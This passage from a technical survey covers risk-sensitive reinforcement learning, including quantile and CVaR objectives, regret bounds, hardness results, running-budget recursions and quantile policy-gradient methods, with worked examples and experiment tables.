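An earlier algorithm, UCB-QRL, used the exact quantile without a buffer. In *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives*, Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues (2025) proved that it has a regret bound of order (2/κ)^H H √(SATH), where the margin κ is a lower limit on the probability of each possible value of the remaining return after any action, under any policy. A finite problem with deterministic rewards always has such a margin, but one rare outcome is enough to make it tiny.

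UCB-QRL's bound grows exponentially with episode length because its analysis applies a quantile at every step, and each application can multiply the error by 2/κ. With κ = 0.1 and H = 10 steps, the factor (2/κ)^H is about 10¹³. UCB-BQRL's analysis tracks the error in the whole return distribution and takes a buffered quantile only at the start state, so the factor 1/β appears only once.

UCB-QRL also plans only with models that respect the margin, so the agent needs a value for κ. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues conjecture that without this restriction the regret can grow linearly with T, which would mean the agent never learns. They suggest starting with a guess for κ and lowering it if the regret appears to grow linearly. They leave the design of a practical planner to future work.

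A bound for fixed buffers existed before either algorithm. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Ma and colleagues, 2022) considers objectives that are weighted averages of the quantiles of the return. Its regret bound is of order L H^(3/2) S^(3/2) √(AT), where L limits how much weight can fall on a narrow band of levels. For CVaR, L is 1/α. For a buffered quantile with a fixed width, L is 1/β, so the bound covers it too. The bound does not cover VaR, which puts all the weight on one level and so has no finite L. UCB-BQRL adds a shrinking buffer, which gives a guarantee for the exact quantile.

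Bastani and colleagues also simplify optimism by having the agent build a single optimistic model instead of searching a whole set of models. In this model, some of the uncertain probability leads to an imaginary state with the highest possible reward. They show that an optimal policy needs only the current state and the reward collected so far, and that rounding the rewards makes planning feasible with only a small loss of accuracy.

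CVaR is easier to learn than a quantile with a narrow plateau. For returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, prove that every learner has regret of order at least √(SAT/α) in some problem. They compare an action that fails with probability α to one that fails with probability α − ε, where the return is 0 on failure and 1 on success. The CVaRs of these actions differ by ε/α, so an agent that confuses them loses little when ε is small. Under VaR, it could lose the full difference between success and failure.

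### Why a narrow plateau is hard for any learner

The UCB-BQRL paper uses this difference to derive a lower bound on quantile regret. Its example extends the ten-step problem to H steps and A possible first actions. One good action fails with probability α − ρ, and all the others fail with probability α + ρ. The good action has a VaR of H − 1 and the others have a VaR of 0. Every wrong choice therefore adds H − 1 to the regret, even though the failure probabilities differ by only 2ρ.

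Telling two such actions apart takes on the order of 1/ρ² attempts, so finding the good one among A takes on the order of A/ρ² episodes. With ρ = 0.001 and two actions, this is about two million. The theorem states that for any T above a constant multiple of A/ρ², every learner has an expected regret of order at least

(H/ρ) √(AT)

in some problem with plateau width ρ.

At T = A/ρ² this expression equals HT, so the learner makes mistakes in a constant fraction of its episodes. The proof does not support the bound for much longer runs. In its example, a standard algorithm for repeated one-step decisions would make only about (A/ρ²) log T mistakes, so its regret would not keep growing like √T. The example does show that no learner can avoid the difficulty of a small ρ, with or without a buffer. But it shows this difficulty growing only as a power of 1/ρ, whereas the first term of UCB-BQRL's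 upper bound grows exponentially in 1/ρ.

### Why exact evaluation is hard even with a known model

The quantile is hard to compute even when the model is known. The paper proves that deciding whether the α-quantile of the return is at most a given number c is PP-hard. This holds even with only two states and one action, so there is no policy to choose.

PP stands for "probabilistic polynomial time". A PP problem is to decide whether more than half of a possibly exponential number of cases have a property that is easy to check in each case. PP includes all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. A problem is PP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in PP. Computer scientists think such a method is very unlikely to exist.

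The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether, given n items with whole-number weights, at least M of the 2ⁿ subsets weigh no more than K. In the corresponding decision process, a fair coin flip at each step determines whether the agent receives a reward proportional to the next item's weight. The total return is then proportional to the weight of a random subset. If α is set to (M − ½)/2ⁿ, the α-quantile of the return corresponds to a weight of at most K exactly when at least M subsets weigh no more than K.

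For example, the subsets of three items with weights 2, 3 and 4 weigh 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9. To check whether at least five subsets weigh no more than 5, set α = 4.5/8. The α-quantile of these weights is 5, so the answer is yes. For six subsets, α is 5.5/8 and the quantile is 6, so the answer is no. These eight subsets are easy to list, but a hundred items have about 10³⁰ subsets. The same proof works for the buffered quantile with a buffer of half the probability of one subset.

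*The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) had already shown that a related problem is PP-complete, meaning that it is PP-hard and belongs to PP. The problem is to decide whether the total cost of a random process that never returns to an earlier state meets a budget constraint with at least a given probability.

These results are less discouraging in practice because the difficulty comes from rewards with many digits, which allow exponentially many different totals. *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* (Ummels and Baier, 2013) shows that for processes without choices, the time needed to compute a quantile grows only polynomially with the size of the numbers involved. Rounding the rewards, as Li and colleagues recommend for their backup, therefore helps here too. Simulation can also estimate the probability of a return below c quite easily, unless the answer depends on differences as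 small as 1/2ⁿ.

### Selling an asset

In a test of UCB-BQRL, an agent has ten periods to sell an asset. Offers range from 0 to 24, and each episode begins with an offer of 5. The agent can accept the current offer s and receive s/24, or reject it and get a new offer in the next period. All 25 offers are equally likely, but the agent has to learn this.

The planner in the experiment is much simpler than the one in the theorems. It searches over six models instead of the whole confidence set: the observed frequencies, one model tilted towards a favourable next offer, and four random variations. It also keeps only one return distribution for each state and period, that of the action with the highest buffered quantile at the original level α. This greedy selection at a fixed level can miss the static optimum. The regret bound does not apply to this version. The experiment ran for 2,000 episodes,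 and even for the exact planner, the bound at α = 0.1 would be uninformative until roughly 50 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, because the return of an episode in this problem is at most 1.

The main comparison was with UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm that also learns a model but maximises the mean. The results are averages over three random seeds. For the two higher levels, the measure is the cumulative gap between a reference value and the policy's quantile. For α = 0.1, it is the cumulative shortfall in mean return.

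| Level α | Lowest offer accepted in the first period | Measure | UCB-BQRL | UCBVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | Shortfall in mean return | 229.00 | 15.73 |
| 0.5 | 22 | Gap in the median | 1.15 | 9.13 |
| 0.9 | 24 | Gap in the 90% quantile | 0.79 | 2.79 |

The thresholds, taken from the best of the three runs at each level, fall as the deadline approaches, and in the last period the agent accepts anything. A lower α makes it settle for less, as expected of a cautious seller. Five other algorithms, including Q-learning and the policy-gradient method PPO, did much worse than both of these on all three measures. The best of the five had a median gap of 114.43.

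The advantage in the median is small in absolute terms. A gap of 9.13 is equivalent to falling one offer below the reference in 219 of the 2,000 episodes, and a gap of 1.15 is equivalent to doing so in 28. The tuning also favoured UCB-BQRL at α = 0.9, because the researchers tuned it separately for each level but the other algorithms only for the median.

The reference value is doubtful because the recursion behind it uses a single distribution per next state when there are more than 4,000 combinations. With 25 possible next offers, even two distributions for each would give 33 million combinations. The reference value therefore relies on much the same simplification as the planner it is meant to evaluate.

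The exact optimum is easy to calculate. To have the best chance of getting at least v, the agent should reject every offer below v until the last period. It then fails only if all nine new offers are below v, which has probability (v/25)⁹. For v = 23 this is 0.47, so the best possible median is 23/24. The simplified planner reaches only 22/24, even when given the true probabilities. A policy with a median of 22/24 would accumulate a gap of 83 from the 23/24 optimum over 2,000 episodes. The reported gap of 1.15 suggests the reference was too low.

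The experiment is least informative about the lower tail, because the main text and appendix report only the mean return of the policies trained for α = 0.1, not their 10% quantile. The same calculation gives a best possible 10% quantile of 19/24, since the probability that nine offers in a row fall below 19 is 0.085. With the true probabilities, the simplified planner has a 10% quantile of only 13/24, although it was designed for this cautious objective, while the policy that maximises the mean and ignores risk has one of 17/24.

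The planner does badly because it applies the 10% level again in every period. In the ninth period, it compares the current offer with the 10% quantile of a random last offer, which is 2, so it accepts almost any offer. The best policy still rejects offers below 19, even though the last offer has a 76% chance of also being below 19. This risk is acceptable because only 11% of episodes reach the last period without a better offer.

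## The tail average of the total return: adding a running budget to the state

Static CVaR, the average return over the worst α fraction of episodes, also has an exact recursion if the agent adds one variable to the state. This variable is the amount of reward by which the agent is above or below a threshold it set at the start, whereas for VaR it is the current risk level.

### An outer search and an inner control problem

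Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula expresses the CVaR of a policy's return Z as a maximum over thresholds η. The agent also maximises over policies, and the order of two maximisations does not matter, so

max over π of CVaR_α(Z) = sup over η of { η − (1/α) min over π of E[(η − Z)₊] }.

The inner problem is to find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below a fixed η. The expected shortfall is an ordinary mean, but the shortfall depends on the whole return. The outer problem is a search over the single number η.

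In the junction example from the section on VaR-Q-learning, the agent first loses 1 or nothing with equal probability. It can then stop, or take a bet that wins 1 with probability 0.92 and loses 1 otherwise. With a threshold of 0, if the agent has lost 1, stopping leaves a shortfall of 1 and betting leaves an expected shortfall of 0.08 × 2 = 0.16, so it bets. If it has lost nothing, stopping leaves no shortfall, so it stops. The expected shortfall over both cases is 0.08. The table gives the value of the expression in braces for each threshold.

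| Threshold η | Smallest expected shortfall | α = 0.05 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0.08 | −1.6 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 0.66 | −12.2 | −0.32 | 0.34 |

The inner problem does not depend on the level α, so the same three shortfalls give the best policy at every level. At 5%, the best threshold is −1 and the agent stops after an early loss, whereas an agent that maximises the 5% VaR would bet after that loss. At 50%, the best threshold is 0 and the agent bets only after a loss. At α = 1, where CVaR is the mean, the agent always bets.

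*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) extends the split to weighted averages of the return's quantiles that give lower quantiles at least as much weight as higher ones. One example is a mixture of the mean and the CVaR, which, unlike CVaR alone, also depends on good outcomes. A concave function of the return replaces the threshold. The method alternates between improving the policy for the current function and recomputing the function from the policy's return distribution.

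For CVaR, the second of these steps sets η to the α-quantile of the current policy's return, and alternating between the steps can get stuck. At α = 0.3, the return of an agent that always stops at the junction has an α-quantile of −1. Stopping after a loss is optimal for η = −1, so the quantile and the CVaR both stay at −1. A search over all values of η finds the policy that bets after a loss, which has a CVaR of −0.27.

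### The running budget

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott solved the inner problem in 2011 by adding a running budget to the state. Let z = −η be the budget at the start. If the agent receives r and the return from the next state onward is Z′, then Z = r + γZ′ and

Z + z = γ(Z′ + (r + z)/γ).

The agent therefore faces the same problem in the next state, with the new budget

z′ = (r + z)/γ.

A positive budget is how much the agent can still lose without falling below the threshold, and a negative budget is how much it still needs to gain to reach it. Dividing by γ is necessary because later rewards count for less, so the agent needs more reward to make up the same shortfall.

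Lim and Malik update their threshold by the same rule with the sign reversed, but Bäuerle and Ott's value function has a separate value for every budget. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the construction in undiscounted episodes of fixed length, where the agent subtracts each reward from the threshold. If the total reward always lies between −B and B, the search over starting thresholds can stay within that range.

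Write x₋ for max(−x, 0), the amount by which x falls below zero. The function to compute is v*(s, z), the highest value of E[−(Z + z)₋] that any policy achieves from state s. Muni and colleagues restate Bäuerle and Ott's operator, originally for costs, in terms of rewards:

(Tv)(s, z) = max over a of γ E[v(s′, (r + z)/γ)].

The best action depends only on the state and the budget, so the agent needs no other memory of the episode.

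### Late rewards and a fixed point of zero

This operator has no reward term, so the agent learns how well it has done only when the episode ends and it can compare its final budget with zero. It gets no signal at all if the episode never ends. A robot that damages itself at the third step of a long episode gets no signal at that step, even if the original problem has a penalty there.

The missing reward also causes a mathematical problem. The zero function is a fixed point of T, and T has no other bounded fixed point because it is a contraction with factor γ. Repeated backups from any bounded table therefore converge to a table of zeros, which is useless for choosing actions. The correct function v* is also a fixed point, but it is unbounded because the shortfall grows without limit as the budget falls.

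Bäuerle and Ott avoid the false solution by restricting which functions the recursion can start from. Among other conditions, a function must never decrease as the budget rises, and at negative budgets it must equal z plus a constant that depends on the state. Exact value iteration can start from such a function, but it is unclear how to keep a Q-learning table or a neural network within this class during training. In episodes of fixed length, the false solution is harmless because the recursion can start from the known final shortfall, but the signal still comes only at the end of the episode.

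### A reward at every step

Muni and colleagues remove both defects by subtracting the shortfall that the agent already has. Their value function is

v̄*(s, z) = max over π of E[z₋ − (Z + z)₋],

and their operator is

(T̄v)(s, z) = max over a of { r̃ + γ E[v(s′, (r + z)/γ)] }, with r̃ = z₋ − (r + z)₋.

The new reward r̃ is the amount by which the step reduces the shortfall. It is negative if the step creates or deepens a shortfall, and zero if the budget is positive before and after the step.

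These rewards add up to the right total because they telescope. Let Rₜ be the discounted sum of the original rewards before step t. The budget at step t is zₜ = (z₀ + Rₜ)/γᵗ, so the discounted new reward is

γᵗr̃ₜ = (z₀ + Rₜ)₋ − (z₀ + Rₜ₊₁)₋.

The intermediate terms cancel in the sum over all steps, leaving (z₀)₋ − (z₀ + Z)₋. The first term does not depend on the policy, so the new rewards rank policies the same way the final shortfall does.

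Muni and colleagues illustrate this with a short trajectory. The discount factor is 0.5, the starting budget is 0 and the original rewards are 1, −3 and 1. In the fourth column, the episode is assumed to end after the third reward.

| Step | Original reward r | Budget z before the step | Reward only at the end | Redistributed reward r̃ | r̃ after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
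| 1 | −3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The agent gets nothing for the first reward, which only creates a surplus. The loss of 3 uses up the surplus of 2 and leaves a shortfall of 1, so the agent gets −1 at once. It gets 1 for the last reward, which makes up part of the shortfall. The discounted sum of the redistributed rewards is −0.25, which equals both the original return, 1 − 1.5 + 0.25, and the discounted value of the single reward of −1 at the end. In a process that runs forever, the agent would never receive that single reward, but the redistributed rewards would stay the same.

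If every reward lies between −r_max and r_max, the return lies between −M and M, where M = r_max/(1 − γ). The return can therefore change the shortfall by at most M, so the new value function is bounded. The main theorem states that T̄ is a contraction with factor γ on all bounded functions and that v̄* is its only fixed point. Repeated backups therefore converge to v̄* from any bounded starting table, including a table of zeros. The outer search then finds the best CVaR from the start state s₀ by maximizing (v̄*(s₀, z) − z₋)/α − z over all budgets z.

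The value function is also constant in z outside the range from −M to M, so an agent can replace any budget beyond this range with the nearest endpoint. At M or above, no return leads to a shortfall, so every action is equally good, and the agent has no reason to increase its return even when it could do so safely. At −M or below, every return leads to a shortfall, and minimising the mean shortfall is the same as maximising the mean return. Unlike a VaR agent, an agent that can no longer reach its threshold therefore still tries to reduce the shortfall.

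### A grid of budgets

The budget is still a continuous variable, so Muni and colleagues restrict it to an evenly spaced grid. After each step, the algorithm rounds the new budget down to a grid point to get a lower bound on the value, or up to get an upper bound. The bounds as stated require rewards that are never positive. This is a mild condition, because subtracting a constant from every reward lowers all infinite-horizon discounted returns by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.

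With spacing Δ, each bound is within γΔ/(1 − γ) of the true value function. The outer search divides by α, so the error in the CVaR can be as large as γΔ/((1 − γ)α). If the agent follows the policy corresponding to the lower bound and rounds its own budget down in the same way, its true CVaR is at least as high as the one computed from that bound.

The factor 1/α makes the guarantee weak when α is small. The experiments use γ = 0.9 and 5,000 grid values between −110 and 110, spaced 0.044 apart. The error bound is 0.4 for the mean, about 8 for the 5% CVaR and about 40 for the 1% CVaR, while returns lie between −100 and 0. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 at the 1% level would take about 200,000 grid values. The actual error may be much smaller, and the gap between the computed upper and lower bounds shows how large it could be in a given problem.

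### Q-learning with budgets

Because the inner problem is a mean, the learner can use the ordinary Q-learning update and does not need the quantile loss. After observing a reward r and a next state s′, it forms the target

y(z) = r̃ + γ max over a′ of q(s′, z′, a′),

where z′ is the rounded and clipped new budget. The reward determines both r̃ and z′ for every possible z. A single transition therefore updates the entries for all budgets on the grid, much as one transition in VaR-Q-learning provides targets for all risk levels.

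The table converges with probability one to the solution on the grid if the step sizes meet the usual conditions and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The agent need not reach every combination of state and budget, because the update also covers budgets it never had. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it does not show how many episodes the agent would need to learn about a rare loss. After training, the outer search picks the best starting budget for each α, and the same table provides the policies for every α.

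Muni and colleagues tested the method on a robot that crosses a 4 × 5 grid with craters. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips sideways or backwards. Each step incurs a penalty of 1, or 10 in a crater, until the robot reaches the goal. They trained Q-learning for 75,000 episodes with ten random seeds and compared it with value iteration, which uses the known transition probabilities. They ran each policy 10,000 times at levels from 0.01 to 1.

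Lower levels gave policies with a shorter lower tail and fewer crater entries. At small α, both methods had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. The two methods agreed closely except at levels between about 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot switches from a corridor along the bottom to a longer, safer route, and Q-learning varied more between seeds. In a separate test, the upper and lower bounds approached a reference value computed with 10,000 budgets as the grid became finer.

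This experiment tests correctness on a small problem where the danger is frequent and moderate. The penalty for a crater is ten times that for a normal step, and a robot that slips a quarter of the time hits many craters in training. Discounting also weakens the penalty for late accidents, so a crater at the eleventh step reduces the return by about 3.5 instead of 10. The main comparison is with a risk-neutral policy, so it does not measure how much faster the agent learns from redistributed rewards than from a single reward at the end. Muni and colleagues leave larger problems, which need function approximation, to future work.

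### Tracking the risk level instead

For several years, many researchers preferred a different extra variable. The budget's range depends on the rewards, but a risk level always lies between 0 and 1. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, by Yinlam Chow and colleagues, built a value iteration algorithm on levels and presented it as the first for this problem with error guarantees. It starts from a correct formula for a fixed policy:

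CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(Z | s′).

Here an adversary multiplies the probability of each next state by ξ(s′), which may not exceed 1/α. The level then changes from α to αξ(s′). At α = 0.05, for example, the adversary can multiply a probability by at most 20. If it doubles the probability of a next state, a factor of at most 10 remains for the rest of the episode, so the level becomes 0.1.

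To find the best policy, the algorithm inserts a maximum over actions inside this minimum. Several later algorithms adopted this step, and Hau and colleagues list a motion planner for automated vehicles among the applications. They refuted the step with a small problem in which an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, it can choose a gamble with a reward of −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise, or a safe action with a reward of 0. In the second, it always receives a reward of 10. The level is 0.5, so the adversary can give the first state any probability from 0 to 1.

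| Adversary's probability for the first state | Value of the gamble | Value of the safe action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 |

The worst case is −14 for the gamble and 0 for the safe action, so no policy achieves more than 0. The recursion returns a value of 4 because it lets the agent respond to the adversary, whose best choice is then 0.6. A finer grid of levels does not remove this error, which comes from the order in which the agent and the adversary choose.

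The mistake can also lead to a bad policy. In another example with two equally likely states and three actions in the first, the recursion computes a 50% CVaR of 100, but the policy it selects has a true CVaR of 0. The third action would achieve 50. Hau and colleagues show that changing one reward can make the loss arbitrarily large, and that such failures can occur at any level strictly between 0 and 1.

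Godbout and Durand trace the false promise to the policy's dependence on the level. In the three-action example, the computed policy takes the second action in the first state at levels up to 0.5 and the first action above that. The recursion leaves the level at 0.5, so the agent takes the second action. The worst half of the resulting episodes are exactly those that pass through the first state, so the true worst case doubles that state's probability. But doubling it would raise the level there to 1, where the policy takes the first action. The recursion therefore never evaluates the second action under the worst case which that action produces.

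Godbout and Durand prove that the recursion's value for a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR. The two are equal only if some worst case for whole episodes can be broken down into levels at which the policy would take the same actions. Markov policies satisfy this condition because their actions do not depend on the level. The VaR recursion avoids this overestimation because the agent, not an adversary, chooses the levels.

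A better algorithm cannot fully fix the problem with using the level as a state variable for CVaR. In the same example, the second action is optimal for a starting level of 0.25, the third for 0.5 and the first for 0.75. Yet in all three cases the agent reaches the first state with a current level of 0.5, so no rule based only on the state and the current level can choose correctly each time. Godbout and Durand therefore recommend training a separate policy for each target level, though they still see a practical advantage in using the level, because its range is the same in every problem.

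They describe the budget method, too, as limited to one starting level. This holds for a single starting threshold, but Muni and colleagues' table covers all starting thresholds. Agents with different target levels can start with different budgets, so the table can give them different actions in the same state.

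## Getting more from each trajectory: predictive CVaR Q-learning and quantile gradients

A table of budgets is practical only when the agent can list every state. In larger problems, the usual method for CVaR is a policy gradient, which adjusts the policy's parameters, such as neural network weights. The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current action probabilities π(a | s), uses the batch to estimate which direction of change in the parameters would improve the objective, and moves them in that direction.

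Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived such a gradient for CVaR, proved that following it leads to a local optimum, and tried it on the game Tetris. For N episodes with returns Z₁, …, Z_N and an α-quantile q̂ among them, the estimate of the gradient is

(1/(αN)) Σ (Zᵢ − q̂) Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

The first sum runs over the episodes with Zᵢ ≤ q̂ and the second over the steps of episode i. At α = 0.05, the first sum includes 20 episodes from a batch of 400, and the agent discards the other 380.

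In the 20 episodes that remain, each factor Zᵢ − q̂ is negative or zero, so the update can make their actions less likely but never directly reinforces the actions of a good episode.

### Blindness to success

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) named the second problem "blindness to success" and demonstrated it in a maze. Reaching the goal earns 16 points, and each step loses 1 point, up to a total of 32. A short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an exponentially distributed number of points with mean 32. Crossing the zone therefore loses 6.4 points on average but about 76 in the worst 5% of crossings. The short path has the best mean return, but a longer path around the zone has the best 5% CVaR.

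The agent trained with the CVaR gradient did not learn to take the long path. During training it took this path in up to half of the episodes of a batch, but none of these episodes was among the worst 5%. In most batches, the worst episodes all had a return of −32 because the agent wandered until the step penalty reached its limit. The quantile q̂ was then also −32, so every factor Zᵢ − q̂ was zero and the gradient vanished.

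Greenberg and colleagues call such a flat stretch at the bottom of the return distribution a tail barrier. If it covers a fraction β of episodes, with β greater than α, the agent can escape only when a batch contains so few of the identical returns that q̂ rises above them. The probability of escape within n updates is at most n exp(−2N(β − α)²). With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, it is below one in ten million even for a million updates. A larger batch makes escape less likely because the quantile estimate is more accurate.

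Their remedy, CeSoR, changes both the risk level and the training data. It starts training at a level of 1, where CVaR is the mean, and lowers the level to α over the first 80% of training. It also samples difficult conditions, such as mazes with a guard, more often and corrects for this with importance weights. In the maze, the agent learns the long path only when both changes are used. With the gradual level alone it learns the short path, and with the difficult conditions alone it remains blind to success.

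CeSoR also did well in a driving test at α = 0.01, where the car ahead brakes hard in about 4% of episodes. It reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% relative to the baselines and avoided the rare accidents that the risk-neutral agent had. But the method requires some control over the training conditions, which is usually possible in a simulator but often not in the real world.

### Predicting the tail at every step

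*Predictive CVaR Q-Learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) needs no such control. It starts from the previous section's threshold method, with fixed-length episodes and no discounting. Let y be the starting threshold η minus the total reward so far, and let Z′ be the return still to come. The episode's total return falls in the tail exactly when Z′ ≤ y.

In the older recursion, the only reward is the final shortfall, which is zero in roughly a fraction 1 − α of episodes. Kim and Min replace the shortfall with two functions, each with a separate version for every time step:

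- the tail value f(s, y, a), which is the mean of Z′ when returns above y count as zero
- the tail probability g(s, y, a), which is the probability that Z′ ≤ y.

For a given policy, with a′ its next action, they satisfy

f(s, y, a) = E[ f(s′, y − r, a′) + r g(s′, y − r, a′) ],

g(s, y, a) = E[ g(s′, y − r, a′) ].

After the last step, f is 0, and g is 1 if y is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. The first equation holds because the remaining return is r plus the return from s′ onward, and r counts only if the episode ends in the tail. Each reward therefore enters the backup immediately, weighted by the probability that the episode will end in the tail. Information about whether it did still has to propagate back from the last step through g. Kim and Min argue that this probability is easier to estimate than the size of a rare shortfall, because the agent only has to count how often episodes end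 in the tail.

The agent takes the action with the highest f − yg, which is the negative of the expected shortfall. The best starting threshold is the η that maximises αη + f − ηg at the first step.

The junction example, where the agent loses 1 or nothing and can then stop or bet, illustrates the calculation for η = 0. After a loss, y is 1. Betting gives f = 0.84 and g = 1, so f − yg is −0.16, compared with −1 for stopping, and the agent bets. After no loss, y is 0, and stopping gives f = 0 and g = 1. At the start, f is 0.5 × (0.84 − 1) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.08, which is the negative of the expected shortfall from the budget method.

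Kim and Min prove a policy-improvement theorem for policies that depend on the state and y. If a new policy chooses the actions with the highest f − yg, where f and g are computed for the old policy, its expected shortfall is no higher than the old policy's in any state at any threshold. When each policy starts from its best threshold, the new policy's CVaR is at least as high as the old one's at every level α. A policy is optimal exactly when choosing actions this way cannot improve it.

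The theorem assumes that returns have a continuous distribution, but the recursion is also exact in the junction example, where they do not, because splitting the tail event at the next step does not require continuity. More importantly, the theorem assumes that f and g are exact, so it does not guarantee that a learner that estimates them improves at every update.

### Exploring levels of caution

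To counter blindness to success, the agent also draws its starting threshold from a normal distribution around the current best value, and narrows this distribution as training proceeds. A high threshold makes the agent behave almost as if it were maximising the mean, and a low one makes it cautious. Each recorded transition updates f and g for every threshold in a grid, as in Muni and colleagues' Q-learning.

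Kim and Min tested a tabular version of the method on two small problems. In a decision tree, the agent chooses up to twice between a random reward and a certain one that ends the episode. In an 8 × 10 grid, the agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and loses 1 per step. The episode ends with a reward of about 50 at the goal or about −50 at an obstacle.

| 10% CVaR of the return | Decision tree | Grid world |
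|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy | 1.96 | −58.37 |
| Predictive CVaR Q-learning | 2.45 | −55.84 |
| Best possible | 2.50 | −53.34 |

The method closes about 90% of the gap to the optimum in the tree but only half of it in the grid. The grid values near −55 suggest that collisions still make up most of the worst tenth of episodes there.

Over ten training runs in the tree, predictive CVaR Q-learning had a steadier learning curve than Q-learning with the older recursion, which settled on a worse policy. In Kim and Min's listing, that baseline starts every episode from its current best threshold, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the new recursion from the benefit of exploration.

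In a further grid test of exploration, agents that began with empty tables failed to find the best route, even when they varied their thresholds. Agents that began with tables fitted to a risk-neutral policy found safer routes, and varying the threshold then made them faster and more consistent. Exploring different levels of caution therefore helped, but it did not overcome blindness to success without a good starting point.

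### A Bellman operator for the quantile gradient

Policy gradients can also draw on more of the batch through VaR, whose exact backup learns from every transition. Yudong Luo and Erick Delage do this in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, which appeared in 2026. They first derive an operator for a table v(s, α) with no separate entry per action, because policy-gradient methods tend to avoid action values, whose estimates are noisy. With the plain quantile loss it is

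(Tv)(s, α) = v(s, α) + λ max over a of { α − P(r + γv(s′, u) < v(s, α)) },

where λ is a step size and u is a uniformly random level, as in VaR-Q-learning. The probability is the chance that the return after action a misses the current value. If some action misses it with probability below α, the value rises, and if every action misses it more often, the value falls. It stays put when the best action misses it with probability α, which is what defines the best α-quantile. With Hau and colleagues' softened loss, a small enough step size and levels kept away from 0 and 1, the operator is a contraction.

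The expression in braces is also an advantage, which measures how good an action is at the current level. This leads to an actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy (the actor) alongside a value function (the critic). The critic learns v for the actor's behaviour, and the actor makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Successful episodes now contribute to the gradient too.

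### Recovering a Markov policy

This actor needs the current risk level as an input, and the agent has to work out that level from the critic while it acts. Luo and Delage expect this to be unreliable with neural networks. They therefore train a Markov policy, which sees only the state, and track the level during training alone:

1. At the start of an episode, the algorithm draws a level between 0 and α and takes the critic's value at that level as the target.
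2. After each reward, it updates the level as in VaR-Q-learning, by comparing the return still needed with the critic's values.
3. It computes the advantage of each action at the level it has reached and updates the policy for that state.
4. It updates the critic at all levels by quantile regression.

Luo and Delage's justification assumes that a single Markov policy maximises the VaR. They take the quantile function of that policy's own returns, not of the best achievable returns. They prove that an agent reproduces the policy exactly if it tracks its reward as above and always picks the action with the highest quantile at its current level. The policy also maximises the average advantage under its own value function. It is not known whether the updates reach this policy from an arbitrary start, and the same question is open for Lim and Malik's operator.

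Restricting the search to Markov policies can also lower the best achievable CVaR. At the junction, the best Markov policy for the 50% CVaR always bets and achieves −0.24, whereas an agent that remembers its early loss achieves −0.16.

### Whether the quantile term changes the objective

The final algorithm adds the two gradients, with a weight ω on the quantile part. The objective it aims at is

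(1 − ω) CVaR_α(Z) + ω E[VaR_β(Z)], with β uniform between 0 and α.

Luo and Delage answer that the extra term leaves the objective unchanged, because the average of the quantiles up to α is the CVaR by definition. They use this average instead of a single VaR so that the agent does not ignore outcomes beyond one quantile. They add that ω can shrink to zero during training, after which the algorithm is the ordinary CVaR gradient, with the same convergence properties.

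The answer is right about the objective, but the update does not follow its gradient exactly. The advantage measures how often an action misses the target, while calculating the gradient of a VaR also requires dividing by the density of returns at that quantile. Leaving out the density changes only the step size when there is one quantile level, but across many levels it gives too little weight to the part of the tail where returns are far apart, which is where the worst returns are. The plain quantile loss also does not account for how far an outcome falls below the target.

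The CVaR gradient supplies the missing information about size, so reducing ω is useful for more than convergence. Luo and Delage reduce ω to zero in two of their three tests and keep it at 0.5 in the maze test.

### Tests with neural networks

All three tests use ten random seeds and only 20 episodes per update, so at α = 0.1 the plain CVaR gradient learns from just two episodes in each update. Luo and Delage added zero-mean noise to the reward in one part of each environment to give a cautious agent a reason to avoid that part. In the maze, the noise is on the shortest path. In LunarLander, it affects landings on the right half of the ground, and in InvertedPendulum, every step the cart spends to the right of a certain point.

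One of the baselines is return capping, a 2025 method by Mead and colleagues that discards reward above a fixed threshold. Its step-by-step rewards are the undiscounted form of Muni and colleagues' redistributed rewards.

| Environment | α | Plain CVaR gradient | Return capping | CVaR and quantile gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.1 | Fails to learn a reasonable policy | High return, but not the safe path on every seed | Quickly learns the safe path |
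| LunarLander | 0.2 | Learns more slowly | High return, but lands on the noisy side more often | Lands on the safe side almost always |
| InvertedPendulum | 0.2 | Cautious, but learns slowly | High return, but enters the noisy region | High return and avoids the noisy region |

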